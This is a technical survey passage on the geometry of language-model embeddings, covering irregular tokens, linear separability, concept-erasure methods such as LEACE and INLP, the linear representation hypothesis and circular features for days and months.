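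The tests don't show that the other 99.9% of tokens are regular, so they put no upper limit on the number of irregular tokens. A test can miss a singularity if the slope changes only slightly or if there are too few neighbours to measure it well, and Robinson and colleagues stress that failing to reject is uninformative.

### Whether singularities reach the output

Robinson and colleagues argue that a longer context can't reliably smooth out local defects in the embedding, even though later layers of a language model process each token together with its context. They argue that if the space of single tokens is not a manifold, then whenever the space of sequences of one length is a manifold, the space of sequences one token longer is not. Their argument assumes that the product of a manifold and a non-manifold is never a manifold. The mathematician R. H. Bing published a counterexample in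 1959, but the assumption does hold for the pinch points and changes of dimension at issue here.

They then give conditions under which the structure of the input survives into the output. Let d be the dimension of a manifold that contains all the tokens, ℓ the length of the token vectors, w the number of tokens in the context window and m the number of output tokens that someone collects. If

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

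then for a generic transformer (the type of network in these models) the output contains a copy of the space of input sequences, singularities included. "Generic" means that exceptions exist but make up a negligible part of all possible transformers. The result builds on *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), which presents a way to reconstruct the shape of a model's token space from its responses, without access to the embedding table.

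For Mistral, Robinson and colleagues take d = 48, and both ℓ and w are 4,096, so 97 output tokens are enough. For GPT-2, with d = 389, ℓ = 768 and w = 1,024, the condition requires 1,038 tokens, which is more than fit in the window. Pythia meets the condition, but Llemma does not. With the smaller dimensions measured at larger radii, all four models meet it.

These values of d are medians, but the theorem requires a manifold that contains every token, including the half whose local dimension is above the median. The required d could therefore be considerably larger. A trained transformer is also not a random choice from all possible transformers, and training could favour the exceptions.

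Even if the theorem applies, it does not predict unstable answers. The copy in the output is continuous, so a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output. Robinson and colleagues nevertheless write in the conference paper's abstract that a response to a prompt with an irregular token will likely be less stable than the response to an equivalent prompt without one. On their poster, they say only that instabilities may result. They inferred this from the geometry and did not measure any responses.

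The poster also suggests that irregular tokens may explain glitch tokens, which are undertrained tokens such as *SolidGoldMagikarp*. That token is not among those rejected in GPT-2.

### Spaces made of several pieces

If the tokens don't lie on one manifold, they may lie on a stratified space, which is made of manifolds of different dimensions joined together, like the wire attached to a metal sheet. Robinson, Dey and Sweet had already proposed this structure for token embeddings in 2024, with each piece having strongly negative curvature, like the surface of a saddle.

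Groups of similar tokens do differ in local dimension. In GPT-2 the estimates have at least three peaks, which Robinson and colleagues label on their poster. The group with the lowest dimensions contains numerals, months, days of the week and compass directions. Single English words come next, and the highest group is mostly fragments. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found that tokens with low dimensions often have semantically coherent neighbours, while tokens with high dimensions do not. They report that each token's local geometry is similar across language models. This makes the lack of overlap between Llemma's and Mistral's irregular tokens harder to reconcile with the idea that irregular tokens reflect real, shared features of the language.

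*Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) looks for separate pieces in the embeddings that language models produce for their inputs, on the hypothesis that the pieces might correspond to different subject areas or levels of predictability. The method uses several "experts", each of which describes an embedding as a combination of dictionary entries, with its own limit on the number of entries. How the inputs divide among the experts suggests where the pieces are. However, several experts can also divide up a single curved manifold, much as several flat maps can cover the Earth. To tell the two cases apart, one has to show that the dimension changes from one part to another.

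In principle, one can reconstruct a mixture of manifolds of different dimensions from a sample of points. Aamari and Berenfeld (2024), in *A theory of stratification learning*, analyse how accurately this can be done and give an algorithm. Their theory assumes that the points are independent random draws from the mixture. Their guarantees therefore do not apply directly to a model's vocabulary, which is a fixed list whose vectors all come from the same training run.

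### Why an irregular space can still have flat boundaries

A singularity does not prevent linear separation. Suppose that all plural nouns lie on the curve (t², t³), which has a cusp at (0, 0), and all singular nouns have a first coordinate of −1 or less. The vertical line at −0.5 separates the two groups perfectly. Since t² is never negative, the whole curve lies to the right of that line, and its shape there does not affect the separation.

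Nor does a smooth space guarantee separation. If the plurals form a circle of radius 2 around the origin and the singulars form a tight cluster at its centre, the singulars lie inside the convex hull of the plurals, so no line can separate them. The circle is as regular as a curve can be. (It isn't a far-fetched shape either, since Karkada and colleagues proved that the main pattern in the month vectors is a circle under their assumptions.)

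We can make the circle and the cluster linearly separable without changing their local structure by giving each word a third coordinate equal to the square of its distance from the origin. The plurals are then at height 4. If the singulars are all within 0.5 of the origin, their heights are at most 0.25, so a horizontal plane at height 1 separates the two sets. The new coordinate bends the original plane into a bowl, but it neither adds nor removes singularities and leaves every local dimension the same. So a method that recovers a space only up to such bending, like the one in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, cannot determine whether an attribute is linearly separable.

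Conversely, a change that has no effect on separability can alter the result of an irregularity test. Stretching the strip in the first example to a hundred times its width keeps every flat boundary flat and every word on the same side, but it moves the corner in the strip's neighbour count from a radius of 1 to a radius of 100. A test that stops at a radius of 50 would detect the corner before the stretch and miss it afterwards.

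Separability depends on which words have the attribute, whereas the tests for irregularity use no labels. By Cover's count, almost no labelling of 50,000 words in 300 dimensions can be separated exactly by a hyperplane, even if the space is smooth. But a space with many singularities still has separable labellings, since one can choose any hyperplane and label the words on one side of it. The two causes that Hanselowski and Gurevych suspected are therefore logically independent, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

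### Testing for a link with classification errors

Irregularity and classification errors could still occur together. A word with several meanings might sit at a singularity and also fall on the wrong side of a boundary, because its vector mixes the senses. A rare word might have an unusual neighbourhood and a badly placed vector because it appeared too rarely in training. The irregularity would not cause the error in either case. A useful study would therefore compare irregular words with regular ones that are equally frequent and have about the same number of meanings. It would fit a boundary for an attribute such as plural on other words, then compare how many words the boundary wrongly includes or wrongly excludes in each group.

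No published study appears to have made this comparison. Jakubowski and colleagues tested their score against the number of meanings each word has, and Robinson and colleagues listed their irregular tokens but did not check whether a classifier misclassifies them.

The 68 rejected tokens in GPT-2 are too few on their own for a sensitive test. If a probe for grammatical number misclassifies 5% of ordinary words, it should make about three errors on 68 of them. It would have to make at least eight on the rejected tokens before chance became an unlikely explanation, and many of those tokens are fragments or adjectives with no grammatical number. It would be better to estimate how much the slope changes around every noun in the vocabulary and check whether errors become more common as the change gets larger.

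The same analysis would work on the static vectors that Hanselowski and Gurevych used, since it needs only a table of distances. Robinson and colleagues processed each language model in about 12 hours on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, and computing distances took nearly all of that time. The number of distances grows with the square of the vocabulary, so analyzing the 11,000 words in the 2019 examples should take less than an hour. The analysis would show whether *Photo* and *joins* lie in an irregular region. If they do, one could remove the words responsible for the irregularity, rebuild the brother-sister category and see whether it still contains them.

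## Removing an attribute from word vectors

The other cause that Hanselowski and Gurevych suspected was attributes that no flat boundary can separate. Researchers can look for such attributes by removing an attribute from word vectors. Comparing linear and non-linear classifiers on intact vectors gives only indirect evidence, because a non-linear classifier can use everything a linear one uses. Researchers therefore first change the vectors so that linear classifiers can't detect the attribute, and then train a non-linear classifier on the changed vectors. If it succeeds, those vectors must still hold the attribute in a non-linear form.

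Suppose two singular nouns are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and two plurals are at (−3, 2) and (3, 2). A horizontal line at height 1 separates the two groups perfectly. Deleting the second coordinate leaves the singulars at −1 and 1 and the plurals at −3 and 3. No single threshold separates them now, but a nonlinear classifier can still identify the plurals as the points more than 2 away from zero. Recovering an attribute after removal can therefore show that the vectors encoded it nonlinearly as well as linearly, but it doesn't show that the linear boundary was inadequate. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two groups of two points.

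Nearly all the experiments on word vectors removed gender, because researchers wanted to keep stereotypes out of systems that use them.

### Subtracting one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the best-known early method in 2016. They took the difference vectors of ten pairs such as *woman* and *man*, found the main direction g among them (scaled to length 1), and replaced each vector v with

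v − (g·v)g,

which scores zero along g. They exempted words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a version of this method works exactly if the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics without error and the method removes every direction spanned by the pairs' differences, not only the main one. The result is equivalent to training on text in which every other word is equally associated with both members of each pair. The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs. For example, removing the direction of *woman* − *man* leaves part of *policewoman* − *policeman* if the two differences point in different directions.

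Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender information that remains in Google's word2vec vectors after this method is applied. They also tested a variant of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in the last coordinate, which users can drop. They labelled words by their original score along *he* − *she* and excluded words that are gendered by definition. K-means clustering then divided the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without using the labels. In a second test, an SVM with a curved boundary, trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words, classified the other 4,000.

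| Vectors | Clusters match gender: before | After | Curved SVM: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, direction subtracted | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GloVe variant, last coordinate dropped | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

For the GloVe variant, "before" refers to ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

These results show that the information remains after the subtraction, but they don't show that it is non-linear. With two clusters, k-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is a hyperplane. This linear boundary still sorted 92.5% of the word2vec words correctly after the subtraction. The SVM with a curved boundary may have relied on the same linear information.

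Some of that trace may not be gender. The most male words included *rookie*, *training camp*, *teammates* and *knee surgery*, and the most female included *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *sew*. A classifier could get many of these right by distinguishing sport from clothing and babies. Similarly, Gonen and Goldberg point out that *nurse* stays close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher* after the subtraction. They regard such groupings as bias, since a system could still treat the words alike. For the geometry of the space, however, it matters whether the classifier is detecting gender or occupation.

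### A frequency component

Word frequency may also affect how well gender can be removed. Double-Hard Debias first deletes one of the directions in which the vectors vary most, because that direction is thought to encode frequency, and then subtracts the gender direction. Aekula, Garg and Gupta (2021), in *[RE] Double-Hard Debias*, tried to replicate its results on GloVe. The figures below show how often k-means clusters matched gender for the top 1,000 male and female words, where 50% is chance.

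| Removed from GloVe | Original paper | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Gender direction | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| Frequency component and gender direction | 59.5% | 70.4% |

The replication found that much more gender information remained, even though Aekula and colleagues tried several random starting points and reported the best result. The original paper does not specify the starting point or whether the vectors were normalised. One of its graphs also shows a best result near 70%, not 59.5%. But the extra step lowered the accuracy by 8.6 points in the original and 9.8 in the replication, so its effect replicated better than the absolute figures. It lowered the total score on Google's analogy questions only slightly, from 70.7% to 70.4%.

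It is less certain that the deleted direction represents frequency. Aekula and colleagues used the direction of second-greatest variation because the original paper reported that removing it gave the best debiasing. A direction chosen for that reason could represent anything that correlates with the gender labels.

### Repeated projection

A better way to find linear traces is to train classifiers for them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier with direction w, replaces every vector v with

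v − (w·v / ‖w‖²) w,

and trains a new classifier on the result. The old direction is now useless, so the new classifier has to find another one. This continues until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to GloVe vectors, using the 7,500 most male, 7,500 most female and 7,500 neutral words among the 150,000 most common. A linear SVM's accuracy at telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is about chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. This is evidence that the projected vectors still contain gender information that a linear boundary can't detect. An SVM with a curved boundary, of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used, was also at chance, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier doesn't prove that the information is gone.

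The initial accuracy is 100% because Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues labelled the words by their score along *he* − *she*, which guarantees that a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction separates the two groups. These experiments can therefore show only what else in the vectors is associated with the labels, and can't reveal a case in which gender is present but not linearly separable.

Much of the gender information remained after the researchers removed the differences of ten hand-picked word pairs. A linear classifier was still 80.7% accurate, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The researchers conclude that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. INLP probably also removed information other than gender, because agreement with human similarity ratings on one test rose from 0.373 to 0.489, and removing gender alone is unlikely to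 explain that increase.

### Making the class means equal

The number of INLP rounds reflects the method more than the attribute. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the male and female means, protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changes the nearest neighbours of other words less.

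*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It calls an attribute linearly guarded if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss (such as the one logistic regression minimises). The paper proves that this holds if and only if all classes have the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss over a class is at least as high as its loss at the class mean. If the means coincide, the classifier can't do better than giving every word the same answer.

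Equal means also make exact linear separation impossible, since the shared mean lies in the convex hulls of both classes. A flat boundary could still classify words with high accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, its formula reduces to

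r(v) = v − [w·(v − μ) / w·δ] δ, where δ = μ₁ − μ₂ and w = Σ⁻¹δ.

μ is the mean of all the vectors, and Σ describes how they vary in each direction. Linear discriminant analysis uses the direction w to read an attribute. LEACE measures the attribute along w and subtracts it along δ. Moving from μ₂ to μ₁ changes the bracketed term by 1, so the subtraction cancels the whole difference between the two means.

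LEACE removes one dimension to erase an attribute with two classes, and two dimensions for an attribute with three. When it erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### What a neural network still finds

After LEACE, a neural network can still recover most of the information about gender from word vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to the GloVe vectors of 21,996 male, female and neutral words. A neural network then told male from female words with 96.3% accuracy.

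They then looked for a projection that gives each class the same distribution of vectors, not only the same mean. Their method, LEOPARD, compares the classes using distances between individual vectors and adjusts the projection until the classes look alike. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The table shows the version that first removes the linear trace with LEACE. The table's last column gives the correlation with human ratings of word similarity.

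| Dimensions kept | Neural network's accuracy on gender | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (original) | 100% | 0.70 |
| 298 (LEACE only) | 96.3% | 0.69 |
| 250 | 80.6% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 65.2% | 0.64 |
| 150 | 55.9% | 0.64 |
| 125 | 51.8% | 0.64 |

The network's accuracy came close to chance only after 175 dimensions were removed, so the trace it uses must be spread widely through the space. Performance on the similarity ratings fell surprisingly little, although that test covers only 196 word pairs.

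Kernel methods add new coordinates computed from the old ones, such as squares and products, and remove the attribute linearly in the enlarged space. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) did this with several kinds of added coordinates, then trained a network to produce ordinary GloVe vectors with the same effect. The removal often worked well against classifiers that used the same coordinates. Their average accuracy fell from over 99% to 59% for polynomial coordinates and 69% for Gaussian ones. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a small neural network classifier reached 97% whichever coordinates the removal used. The neural network classifier also reached 97% after plain linear removal, so the added coordinates gave no extra protection against it.

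For example, suppose the singulars are at −2.24 and 2.24 on a line and the plurals are at −3, −1, 1 and 3. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 5, so a classifier that uses only the coordinate and its square, trained with a convex loss, learns nothing. But the classes share no points, so a more flexible classifier can separate them perfectly.

Newer methods try to block every classifier. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a general measure of statistical dependence between the vectors and the attribute in many small steps. They used language-model embeddings of biographies and tweets, not word vectors. On BERT embeddings, the best earlier methods they tested left gender or race recoverable at 8 to 14 points above chance, while theirs brought several non-linear classifiers close to chance.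 How much other information was lost depended on the model. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and profession labels to guide the removal, predictions of people's professions became only slightly less accurate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an encoder whose output is independent of the attribute, and a decoder that rebuilds the original vector from that output and the attribute's value.

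Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could prevent every non-linear classifier from recovering the attribute without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Showing that a few classifiers do no better than chance can't refute the conjecture.

### How removal can create a curved trace

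LEACE can produce a curved trace from an attribute that was purely linear, so the 96.3% does not necessarily measure how much of gender GloVe encodes non-linearly. Suppose each word has one coordinate for topic (1 for sport, −1 for home) and one for gender (1 for male, −1 for female), and that the topics are unevenly divided between male and female words.

| Words | Number | Topic, gender | After LEACE |
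|---|---|---|---|
| Male, sport | 80 | (1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Female, sport | 20 | (1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Male, home | 20 | (−1, 1) | −1.6 |
| Female, home | 80 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 |

The difference between the class means is (1.2, 2), because male words are mostly about sport. LEACE subtracts half of this difference from every male vector and adds half to every female one. This sets the second coordinate to zero and shifts the first by 0.6. Both classes now have a mean of 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But a threshold at zero still classifies 80% of the words correctly, and a curved classifier can classify them all correctly with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1.

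In the original vectors, gender had its own coordinate, so a straight boundary was enough to separate it. The alternating pattern appeared only because LEACE subtracted some topic along with gender. INLP would remove the gender coordinate in its first round and topic in its second, leaving nothing to find. This may partly explain why a network did better after LEACE (96.3%) than after INLP (85.0%), although INLP also removed many more dimensions.

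He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the problem in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If two attributes are associated, making the mean vectors for the first attribute equal, both overall and within each group defined by the second, removes every linear trace of the second. They tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. In all four, the attribute that LEACE was meant to erase was still detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute.

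Occupation and topic are associated with gender in ordinary text, so this effect is likely in GloVe. There is also a theoretical reason to suspect it. If the vectors were normally distributed, LEACE would leave nothing for any classifier to find, because the labels depend only on each word's score along one direction. Anything a classifier can still find must therefore come from clusters or other departures from normality, which need not be related to gender.

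A control experiment could measure this by labelling the words with the highest and lowest scores along a random direction in GloVe, applying LEACE and training the same network. If the network recovered these arbitrary labels with about 96% accuracy, the result for gender would not be evidence of how the space encodes gender.

### Whether a model uses the information

Removal can also test whether a language model uses an attribute, which a probe alone can't show. The test is whether the model's predictions get worse without the attribute. Belrose and colleagues ran this test for part of speech, applying LEACE to the input of every layer in seven language models. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.66 when they removed random directions instead.

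They take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The altered Pythia did worse than a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies, which would have a loss of 2.66, so the removal probably disrupted more than grammar. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, well below the 2.90 that a predictor using only token frequencies would have.

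The experiment tests only the linear trace. To show that a model uses a nonlinear trace, researchers would have to remove that too and compare the damage with the damage from a random change of the same size. The gender experiments on word2vec and GloVe can't show whether a model uses a nonlinear trace, because they don't involve a language model that could use the information.

### Number and tense

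None of these studies removed number or tense from word vectors. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues mention tense as an attribute one might want to remove, but tested only demographic ones.

Grammatical number would make a cleaner test than gender. Its labels come from grammar, not from a score along a chosen direction, so separability would not be guaranteed. Most nouns also have both a singular and a plural form, which keeps topics balanced between the two classes. If sport and home were equally common among male and female words in the example above, LEACE would remove only the gender coordinate and create no alternating pattern. A study could fit LEACE on half of the nouns, train a neural network on their altered vectors, and test it on the other half, keeping both forms of each noun in the same half.

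LEACE would probably leave some trace of grammatical number in word vectors, because plural offsets differ between classes such as fruit and people. If the plural moves fruit words one way along some direction and an equal number of other words just as far the opposite way, these movements cancel when the singular and plural vectors are averaged, so LEACE doesn't remove them. A network that can tell fruit from other words could then use them to recover number.

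## Linear and curved features inside language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from tables with one vector per word, but interpretability researchers mainly study the vectors inside a language model. A token starts with its vector from the input table, and each layer adds another vector that depends partly on the surrounding tokens. The same word therefore has a different vector at every layer and in every sentence, and an attribute may have a flat boundary at some layers or in some contexts but not in others.

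### Strong, weak and causal versions

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became popular after a 2022 paper claimed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some of them are. One counterexample refutes the strong version, and their survey lists several. A type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion, and some language models place numbers on a spiral. If these layers are spheres, the inner ones lie inside the convex hull of the outer ones, so no flat boundary can separate them. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows other features to be curved.

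The causal version concerns pairs that differ in a single attribute, such as *king* and *queen*. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed it in 2024 as three connected claims: all the pairs' offsets share a direction, a linear probe can measure the attribute, and adding a vector can change it. The added vector should also leave unrelated attributes alone. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

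Pr(z | ℓ + αm) = Pr(z | ℓ),

where ℓ is the model's vector for the context, m the vector of the attribute, α any multiple of it and z an unrelated attribute.

A claim about whether a feature is linear can be refuted if it is limited to one model, layer, feature and dataset, as Lee and colleagues recommend, and specifies whether the model uses the feature or the feature is merely readable. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white disc. When researchers instead probed for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, a linear probe at the fourth layer was 99% accurate.

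A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be 1 for discs of the player to move and −1 for the opponent's, and let the second be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0), so no line separates the colours. Colour is then the kind of attribute that Hanselowski and Gurevych suspected, present in the vectors but not linearly separable. This is not a defect in the vectors, since a line can separate the values of each of the two attributes that determine colour.

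### Plural, gender and animals in the output vectors

At a model's last layer, linear structure has a simple source. The probability of the next word y after a context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final internal vector and γ(y) the word's output vector. It follows that

log [P(dogs | x) / P(dog | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(dogs) − γ(dog)).

The offset from the output vector for *dog* to the one for *dogs* is a linear probe that measures how strongly the context favours *dogs* over *dog*. If all plural offsets pointed the same way, one direction would measure how strongly a context favours a plural, whatever the noun. Park, Choe and Veitch looked for shared directions in Llama 2 7B and found them for plural, gender, translation and countries with their capitals, among others, but not for things and their parts.

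The model's predictions do not determine the angles between output vectors. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all the dot products unchanged but alters the angles. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore defined a new product for measuring them, the causal inner product. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, compute it as

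⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′,

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This has the same effect as whitening, which stretches the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Attributes that can change independently, such as a word's gender and its language, should then be at right angles.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to categories without a natural opposite, such as animals. Their theory predicts that *mammal*, *bird*, *reptile* and *fish* form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent). It also predicts that the step from *animal* to *mammal* is at right angles to the vector for *animal*, so going from *mammal* to *bird* doesn't change a word's score as an animal. They reported this geometry for 957 WordNet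 concepts in Gemma and added Llama 3 in the published version.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied that random data give similar results. This is true of the simplex because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

The right angles can also arise without any meaning. Suppose N words have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Let a be the average of all N vectors and m the average of any k of them. Then a·a = 1/N and m·a = 1/N, so

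(m − a)·a = 0.

The difference between the vector for part of the list and the vector for the whole list is orthogonal to the whole list's vector, whether the k words are mammals or five-letter words. Whitening makes this more likely in real data because it can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal.

Lee and colleagues add that Park and colleagues' comparison with random vectors doesn't resolve the objection. If a random vector r replaces *animal*, the dot product of *mammal* − r with r is close to −‖r‖², which is never zero, so the random case automatically fails the test.

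These objections concern angles and shapes, and don't explain why some directions also fit words that weren't used to estimate them. Marinov and colleagues tested 28 pairs of languages in three models, projecting each pair of translated words onto a direction estimated from the other pairs. In Qwen3-4B, differences between random words averaged about zero, while most language pairs scored clearly higher. Gender separated cleanly, but Dutch and Swedish separated only weakly. The researchers accept that whitening could produce the right angles between most languages, so they rely on the exceptions, which follow known relationships between languages.

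*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives better evidence for a hierarchy. In word2vec vectors for parts of WordNet, the directions of greatest variation separated broad branches first and finer ones later, and the same pattern appeared in language models. Random vectors would not be expected to split along a taxonomy. The paper attributes the pattern to how often words occur together and concludes that it does not require exact right angles between concepts.

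The theory behind the causal version covers only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method of Park and colleagues also needs concepts that are single tokens, so it can't test whether a model represents Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

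### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one direction. They grouped the entries of sparse autoencoders by the angles between them and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

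Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as what month is four months from January. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 correctly and Mistral 125. The researchers then moved the starting day or month to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 10 of the 144 questions right, slightly fewer than guessing would. The months can therefore be read from GPT-2's vectors, but there is no sign that the model uses their circle for this task.

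Whether a circle contradicts the hypothesis depends on the definition of "linear". Engels and colleagues call it linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, but not in the sense that a single direction represents it.

Flat boundaries can still separate many groups of points on a circle. Suppose the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with 30 degrees between neighbours. Along the direction from the centre to one month, that month scores 1 and its neighbours score cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so a perpendicular line halfway between them separates the month from the rest with a margin of about 0.07. The same method works for any run of consecutive months.

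| Set | Separable from the other months? | Widest margin |
|---|---|---|
| One month | yes | 0.07 |
| Three in a row, such as June to August | yes | 0.18 |
| Six in a row | yes | 0.26 |
| Every other month | no | none |

Every other month forms a regular hexagon, and the other six form a second hexagon around the same centre. The hexagons overlap, so no line separates the two groups, and the best line classifies only seven of the twelve months correctly. Lines can produce 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) = 134 of the 4,096 possible labellings of these points, by Cover's formula.

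The limit applies only to that plane. Karkada and colleagues also predict faster oscillations, including a coordinate that changes sign every month, which would separate alternate months. They find that co-occurrence between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. If the decay were exactly exponential and the embedding had enough dimensions to include the coordinate, the coordinate would be at least 18% as large as the circle's radius. The margin for alternate months would then be at least as large as the margin for three consecutive months.

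It is less clear whether the points between two days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moves a day's vector towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after, as if positions on the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this shift in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. When they moved a day halfway to its neighbour along the circle, the model's prediction of a train's departure time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size along a direction outside the circle, taken from prompts about early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

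In ordinary web text, the vectors for one weekday had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius in the plane of the circle, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then substituted each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's average. The scatter fell to 0.23, so most of it came from contexts that shifted all seven days together. A line in this plane could therefore separate Monday from Tuesday accurately within one sentence but still make many errors across sentences. Static embeddings don't have this source of error.

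Known circles are also rare. Researchers who examined about 2,000 groups of entries in Mistral 7B report in a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that only the days and months looked clearly interesting. Their method could have missed other shapes, especially those that need more than two dimensions.

### One attribute, several directions

An attribute can have a reliable direction within one kind of example and a different direction in another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this on 46 image models. They compared pictures that showed two and three as dots, fingers, handwritten digits or spheres. Within each form, they matched similar pictures and measured how well the differences between "two" and "three" agreed in direction.

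Agreement was better than chance in every case within a form, but in only 47% of cases between forms. In a model trained on labelled images, the average cosine was between 0.45 and 0.59 within a form and no more than 0.05 between forms. For the change from dry to wet, 98% of the tests within one kind of scene or object succeeded, but only 18% of those between kinds did.

A linear classifier might still separate two from three across all four forms, since a flat boundary doesn't require the differences between them to be parallel. Plural offsets also vary, but less. The average offsets for fruit and people differ but share a component. Models trained on captioned images had more consistent directions, perhaps because a caption uses the same word for three fingers and the digit 3.

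The hypothesis also needs a definition of "the same direction". According to Yao and colleagues, what the hypothesis means depends on which transformations a researcher treats as mere changes of description. Angles, for example, are meaningful only if all of these transformations preserve them, as rotations and uniform scaling do. On this view, Park and Golechha disagree about which inner product makes right angles meaningful.

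The same analysis shows that a probe's weights and an offset are different kinds of object. Suppose both are (1, 1), and we then double every word vector's second coordinate. The offset becomes (1, 2), but the weights must become (1, 0.5) to give each word the same score as before. Whether the two point the same way therefore depends on the choice of axes.

### What this means for probes

A probe may misclassify a word because it was trained on the wrong attribute, as the Othello probes were. *Police* has no plural ending but takes a plural verb, and *news* ends in *s* but takes a singular verb. If a model represents which verb form a word takes, a probe trained to classify words by their endings will get both wrong. Relabelling the words by verb agreement would remove these errors.

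Number and tense show little sign of needing curved boundaries inside language models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes and small neural networks on 25 models to predict inflection, which includes both attributes. For English, the linear probes were about 90 to 100% accurate at every layer, and the neural networks followed the same pattern. Accuracy was lowest for Turkish, at roughly 80 to 90%.

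Rare words and rare grammatical categories accounted for most of the errors, with comparatives and superlatives among the worst. Static embeddings show a similar pattern, but the cause may be different. The probe has few examples to learn from when a category is rare in the test sentences, so the errors don't prove that the model represents those forms badly. Training the probe on equal numbers of each form would help distinguish the two explanations.

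### When adding a vector fails

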